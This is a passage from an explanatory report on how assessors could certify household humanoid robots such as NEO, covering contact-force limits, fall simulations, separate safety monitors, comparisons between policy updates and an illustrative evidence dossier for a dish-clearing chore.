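at a distance r from the joint. If a shoulder motor delivers 40 newton-metres, a hand half a metre away pushes with 80 N, but an upper arm that traps someone 25 cm from the joint pushes with 160 N. A simulator can compute the force along the whole arm in a million postures. Force changes smoothly with posture, so engineers can infer what happens between the tested postures, which they can't do with mugs and bread knives. They can then press the real arm against a force sensor in the postures with the highest predictions, and in others chosen at random. Without the random ones, nobody would notice a posture for which the simulator wrongly predicted a low force.

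Capping the robot's speed protects a child's head better than making the robot lighter. In ISO's spring formula, the peak force rises in proportion to speed but only with the square root of the effective mass. The robot's weight has little effect on that mass because a child's head weighs only about 2.7 kg. Halving NEO's weight would cut the force by about 7%, while halving its speed would cut the force by half. Low weight matters much more in a fall, where the energy rises in proportion to the robot's mass.

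The repair site iFixit lists a head injury criterion (HIC) below 250 for NEO. Crash engineers calculate it as

HIC = (t₂ − t₁) × A^2.5

where A is the head's average acceleration between times t₁ and t₂, in multiples of gravity, over whichever interval gives the highest value. A head that accelerates at 49 g for 15 milliseconds scores about 250. When a 133 kg wheeled robot hit a child dummy's head, the score was 44 at 1.5 m/s and 549 at 3.1 m/s, so NEO's figure is plausible at walking speed. An assessor would still need to know the speed, the part of the robot and the size of the head in the test. HIC is also the wrong measure for a fall onto a child, because a head pinned to the floor hardly accelerates while the robot crushes it.

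Low gear ratios also limit force. 1X's *NEO's Hands* reports ratios of about 5:1 to 15:1, compared with 100:1 or 200:1 in many other robot hands. The motor's inertia, as felt at the finger, grows with the square of the ratio, so a 100:1 gear multiplies it by 10,000 and a 10:1 gear by 100. Someone whose hand blocks a low-geared finger can push it back.

NIST, the US measurement institute, has made the kind of paired comparison that such claims need. A 1.9 kg wooden block hit a lower leg at about 2 m/s. The measured peak force was 430 N and the simulated one was 398 N, or 7% lower, and the impact lasted 36 milliseconds in both. That is a good match, but the engineers appear to have derived the stiffness of the flesh from the same comparison, so the model would need a second test at another speed. A manufacturer whose simulation has the same error should keep simulated forces at least 7% below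 the limit.

However, a robot's parts wear out. iFixit puts the life of the tendons at 100,000 cycles at peak load, and nobody yet knows how well impact padding holds up over years of heat and humidity. For one electrical test, ISO requires testing both a new robot and one that has had a lifetime's typical use. Assessors could reasonably ask for the same when testing padding and force caps.

### Simulated falls and dummies

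Simulation can help show how a fall develops, where the robot lands, and how much a pad reduces the impact. It can't support a claim that NEO's falls are harmless, because a fall onto someone can release over a hundred times the energy that ISO's contact limits allow.

*Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* reports 1,300 simulated falls of a 42 kg humanoid: 400 after a push, 400 after a power cut, 400 after hitting an obstacle and 100 after slipping. The parts that hit the ground hardest matched the damage on scrapped robots. The paper fits its padding model to drop tests on a 12 mm sample, and the model then correctly predicted the pressure pattern under an 18 mm sample not used in the fitting. Assessors should look for a check like this, because a model that has only been shown to reproduce the data it was fitted to may fail on anything else.

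The real falls were onto floors, and the team used a sandbag to test impacts on other objects. Padding cut the arm's peak pressure on the bag from 19.4 to 8.0 megapascals. This supports the claim that padding reduces pressure, but it doesn't establish the risk of injury, because a sandbag has no bones that could fracture.

An update can also change how a robot falls. The simulated robots ran the same walking policy as the real one, and a robot running a new policy might stumble differently. Falls after a power cut are an exception, because once the motors go limp only the robot's posture and momentum matter. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) reports that a robot with no motor torque hit harder than one that controlled its fall. Limp falls could therefore provide a cautious estimate of impact force that remains valid after most updates.

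Simulated falls would not show everywhere the robot might land. In *SafeFall* (2025), which used over 5,000 simulated falls, the robot learned to extend an arm to absorb energy and protect its head. That arm could hit a toddler whom a limp robot would have missed. The scores measured forces on the robot, as most fall research does. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also scores the kinetic energy of each moving part, as a sign of the damage that part could suffer in a collision. Researchers could use the same number to estimate the danger to a person in the part's path.

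A maker could simulate 5,000 falls, then physically reproduce the 20 worst and 20 chosen at random, using instrumented dummies the size of an adult and a toddler. The padded humanoid survived more than 30 falls, while the unpadded one usually broke within three, so these tests might use up two padded robots.

Car safety organisations already restrict what simulated bodies can be used to show. Euro NCAP's *Pedestrian Human Model Certification* checks that a simulated pedestrian moves like other accepted models and that its head hits the car at the right time. These checks use generic car fronts, which engineers may not use to calculate injuries. ANCAP (2026), the Australasian car safety programme, includes virtual tests alongside sled tests and dummies in its frontal-crash protocol. Similarly, an assessor might accept a simulation with a toddler model as evidence of whether a robot's arm would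 reach a child's head, but still require a dummy to measure the impact.

### A monitor separate from the policy

A safety monitor is a small program that can override the policy's commands. It measures the distance to the nearest person many times a second and normally passes the commands to the motors unchanged. When someone comes too close, it slows the robot or brings it to a controlled stop. The assessor then has to judge a detector and a few rules, which is much easier than judging a policy with millions of learned parameters.

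The safety computer inside Agility Robotics' Digit is a monitor of this kind. heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* reports that the robot's safety functions meet performance level d, which means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. The newest model, Digit 5, stops or sits when people come near, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Its person detection runs on a computer that NVIDIA sells for safety functions. Agility has logged more than 65,000 hours of operation, but the earlier Digits worked behind barriers, so those hours provide almost no evidence of how well Digit 5 detects people.

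A monitor can restrain a remote operator as well. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, applied a similar filter to a remotely operated humanoid, using depth cameras to sense its surroundings. NEO's operators would need the same limits, and so would stage robots. Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, reports that engineers considered the robot to be working "as intended", which may be true if its routine had no rule about bystanders.

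The distance at which the monitor reacts has to allow for the person's movement. A robot moving at 0.5 m/s might need 0.3 seconds to detect someone and another second to halt. It would travel 0.15 m before braking and 0.25 m while braking. An adult walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers 1.95 m in those 1.3 seconds, so the monitor has to react at

0.15 + 0.25 + 1.95 = 2.35 m

With a limit of 1.5 m, the robot and the person would collide after about 0.8 seconds, while the robot was still moving at about 0.26 m/s. The robot would stop in time only if the person approached at less than about 0.85 m/s.

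A robot that has stopped can still fall. NEO is 1.68 m tall, so if it topples towards someone 1.5 m away, its head can hit them. Sitting down removes most of this danger, but a robot that took three seconds to sit would have to start when an approaching person was still about 5 m away, and most kitchens are too small for that.

The monitor also depends on its detector. If people approach the robot 20 times an hour and the detector misses one approach in 10,000, it will miss somebody every 500 hours on average. The safety computer's one failure per million hours hardly matters by comparison. But a maker can test the detector directly. By the rule of three, 30,000 approaches without a miss would show that it misses fewer than one in 10,000. A dummy on rails, making one approach a minute, could complete them in three weeks. The approaches would have to vary, with dummies crawling, sitting under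 a table or wearing a blanket. Simulated images could add more variety if engineers checked some of them against real ones.

Researchers have also tried to prove that monitors work, often with control barrier functions. Let h be the distance to a person minus the smallest distance allowed. The monitor permits only movements for which

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a constant. If γ is 1 per second, the robot may close the gap at 0.5 m/s when it has 0.5 m to spare, but only at 0.1 m/s when it has 0.1 m. It follows that h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−γt), which never reaches zero, so the robot never crosses the line. If the policy's command would break the rule, the monitor substitutes the closest command that obeys it. The robot can then slow down or swerve and carry on with the chore.

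The proof is correct for the robot and the distances in the equations, which may differ from the real ones. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), which applies this method to learned policies, lists collisions that still occur. The filter protects only the hand, so elbows and upper arms can hit things. Noisy depth readings give objects the wrong shape, and the arm doesn't follow its commands exactly. If a person walks towards the robot faster than it can back away, no command satisfies the rule.

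Ghosh, Sow and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*, tested several filters on a simulated humanoid among stationary obstacles. With five obstacles, four of the five filters they compared had no collisions. With 30 obstacles, all five had collisions, and the filter that used a simulated force to push the robot away from obstacles did worst, spending 646 time steps in collision. Yet the same filter had the fewest collisions when the team delayed the distance readings. Some runs also returned "No Solution", which suggests that the filter found no command that satisfied all its rules. The study covered only one benchmark task, but it shows a good use of simulation, which lets engineers corrupt a sensor signal without endangering anyone. An assessor should ask what the filter does when it has no permitted command.

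The robot also needs a rule for when to restart. Of Wen's 126 events involving humanoids and people, six were mishaps during a stop or restart, and eight involved a startled person. A robot that resumes as soon as it loses sight of a child may start moving while the child is crouching behind it.

### Comparing an update with the previous version

A maker that updates its robots' control policy every month can't repeat millions of hours of real-world testing each time. But it can run the old and new versions through the same simulated scenarios and claim that the new one is no worse, because simulation errors that affect both may largely cancel out.

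Say that the old version fails in 120 of 10,000 scenarios and the new one in 100, and that both fail in 40 of them. The update has fixed 80 failures and introduced 60. The change in the failure rate and its standard error are

(60 − 80) / 10,000 = −0.2 percentage points, and √(60 + 80) / 10,000 ≈ 0.12 percentage points

The new version fixed 80 failures and introduced 60, which is just enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that it fails less often in these scenarios. But if the fixed failures mostly involved chipped plates and ten of the new ones involved a child, the update made the robot more dangerous. The maker should therefore compare the versions separately for each type of harm, as Waymo does for its groups of scenarios.

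Small increases in the failure rate can also compound. If the maker accepts any version that fails up to 5% more often than the last, a year of monthly updates could raise the failure rate by about 80%, because 1.05¹² is about 1.8. Each version should therefore also be compared with the one the assessor originally certified. Some scenarios should stay hidden from the developers, who might otherwise train the policy on them.

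Updating the policy can also make the simulator's validation out of date. Paired trials may have shown that the simulator accurately models how the old policy gripped plates by the rim, but a retrained policy might slide plates along the robot's palm, a contact that nobody has checked. The new policy might also exploit a fault in the simulator, such as an object that sticks to an open hand, which would raise the simulated score even though the real robot had become worse.

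The maker can compare the new version's simulated speeds, forces and postures with those in the paired trials. If the trials covered hand speeds up to 0.5 m/s and 12% of the new version's simulated contacts are faster, the new version needs paired trials at those higher speeds. A retrained camera network also needs a new comparison of real and simulated images.

### A dossier for one chore

A maker might claim that its 30 kg robot puts away dishes, does not handle knives, and stops when anyone comes within 1.5 m of it. The table shows a dossier for this claim. The figures are illustrative, and the robot is as tall as NEO.

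| Claim | Simulated evidence | Real evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm never presses harder than 140 N | Highest force in a million postures: 128 N | Highest force in 200 postures, half of them random, on new and worn robots: 133 N | Limits for children; fingers in a closing cupboard |
| It drops fewer than one dish in 100 | 0.6% of 100,000 dishes | 4 of 1,000 dishes in paired trials | Broken glass on the floor |
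| It never picks up a knife | None in 50,000 loads containing knives | None in 3,000 loads with blunt copies, in 300 kitchens | Graters, peelers, knives under plates |
| It stops when anyone comes within 1.5 m | Detector missed 11 of 200,000 approaches | Detector missed none of 30,000 approaches by dummies | People who reach it before it stops |
| Its falls injure nobody | 5,000 falls, none onto a person | 20 falls onto a sandbag | Force on a person, especially a child |
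| Each update is no worse | 10,000 fixed scenarios | 300 paired trials of movements new to this version | Harm too rare to appear in either version |

An assessor could accept the force limit for adults. The simulator slightly underestimated the force, but all the real measurements, including those with random postures and a worn robot, stayed under 140 N. The 140 N limit is based on healthy adults, so the certificate could not extend it to children.

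The evidence on dropped dishes is also sound. Four drops in 1,000 real dishes put the drop rate below about 0.9% with 95% confidence, and simulation can narrow the estimate because drops are common enough to compare simulated rates with real ones. But at a rate of 0.9%, a household with 30 dishes a day could have one dropped every three or four days. An assessor might accept the number and require the robot to report breakages.

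The real loads support a rate below one knife incident per 1,000 loads, but not a claim that incidents never happen. The simulated loads can't lower that limit, even though they had no incidents. If 10,000 robots each emptied one dishwasher a day, a rate of one in 1,000 would mean ten incidents a day. The trials also covered only 300 kitchens, so up to 1% of homes could have a knife rack or lighting that consistently causes the robot to make errors.

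The detector passes its test, but the stopping claim fails because an adult walking at an ordinary speed reaches the robot before it halts. Slowing the robot would not be enough, since the walker alone covers 1.95 m in that time. The maker has to extend the distance or make the robot stop sooner. The 11 simulated misses can still help in planning real trials. If nine of them involved a child under a table, the next trials should put a dummy there.

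The assessor should reject the claim about falls. A sandbag can't show injuries, and the simulated falls missed people only because the monitor had stopped the robot 1.5 m away, a distance that a robot 1.68 m tall can reach when it falls. The claim about updates is acceptable if the maker also compares each version with the certified one.

The assessor could certify a robot that works in an empty kitchen and sits down when somebody opens the door, provided that it can sit before that person reaches it. This is less than the maker asked for, but the robot would still be a useful product for someone who runs the dishwasher at night.

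### Signs of a weak dossier

A weak dossier may contain far more simulated runs than this one. If a maker reports 99% coverage without stating the domain, the assessor can't tell whether it means 99% of kitchens, of objects, or of a list the maker wrote itself. Without paired trials, the assessor can't distinguish a good simulator from a program that always reports success. A tolerance of 12% and a measured error of 11.5% suggest that the maker chose the tolerance after seeing the error. A dated test plan, lodged with the assessor before the trials, would show whether it did.

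Other signs take more reading to find. The real trials may have used an earlier version of the software than the simulated ones. The maker may have counted chores that a remote operator rescued as successes, or tested 20 versions and submitted the best without mentioning the rest. A dossier in which the robot passed every test also deserves suspicion. Either the robot is very good or the tests were too easy to show its limits, and the assessor can find out which by asking for the hardest test that the robot failed.

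### Adding chores one at a time

One objection is that few people would pay $20,000 for a robot that only puts away dishes in an empty kitchen. Buyers want a household humanoid because it can do many chores, and each limit on its use removes some of those chores. Industrial customers do buy humanoids for narrow tasks. Agility has about $300 million in multiyear orders for Digit, whose previous model was known mainly for stacking plastic bins. But a family that may fill only one dishwasher a day has much less work for such a robot than a warehouse that moves bins all day.

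Defenders of narrow claims reply that the maker can start with one chore and add others as the evidence grows. Agility applies this approach to locations instead of chores. Its chief business officer, Daniel Diez, says "the path to getting to the home is through industry", which is also the company's business plan, since it sells to industry.

The reply is partly right, because the force limit, the detector and the fall tests would apply to folding towels almost as well as to dishes. The second chore should therefore take less work to certify than the first, although the evidence about dropped plates and knives would not apply to folding towels.

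New chores can also interfere with old ones. Ten permitted chores make 45 pairs for the maker to consider, and 50 make 1,225. The robot might leave a laundry basket on the route it uses to carry glasses, or handle plates after cleaning the toilet. If one network performs every chore, the maker also has to retest how the robot handles dishes after teaching it to fold towels.

Some chores can't be added to the list under the 1.5 m limit. A robot that helps an old man out of bed has to touch him, so its maker would need a new safety claim with much stricter evidence about force and falls. Adding chores one at a time is therefore a good route to a robot that tidies, washes and folds while people keep their distance, but it is much harder for personal care, which may be where a robot would help most.

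### What owners will ask for

Owners will not keep to the permitted list. Someone will tell the robot to put the bread knife away as well, or to carry on with a grandparent nearby. Others may cover a sensor with a tea towel, or use the headset to steer the robot through a chore it would otherwise refuse. Safety engineers call this reasonably foreseeable misuse, and a maker has to plan for it.

Requests can take endless forms, so a maker can't test them all, but it can more easily test limits on what the robot does. A cap on electric current holds whatever the owner asks. A rule against closing the hand on a blade applies to a spoken request, a remote operator and a mistake by the policy, though it works only if the robot recognises the blade. The monitor that enforces these limits should have no off switch in the owner's app, and it should also check commands from anyone piloting the robot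 by headset.

The limits also have to be tolerable to the robot's owner. If people pass through the kitchen 20 times an hour, a robot that stops each time will take all evening to wash the dishes, and its owner will look for a way around the monitor. Trials in volunteers' homes should therefore record every attempt to override a limit. If owners succeed once a day, the assessor should judge the robot by how it behaves with the monitor off.
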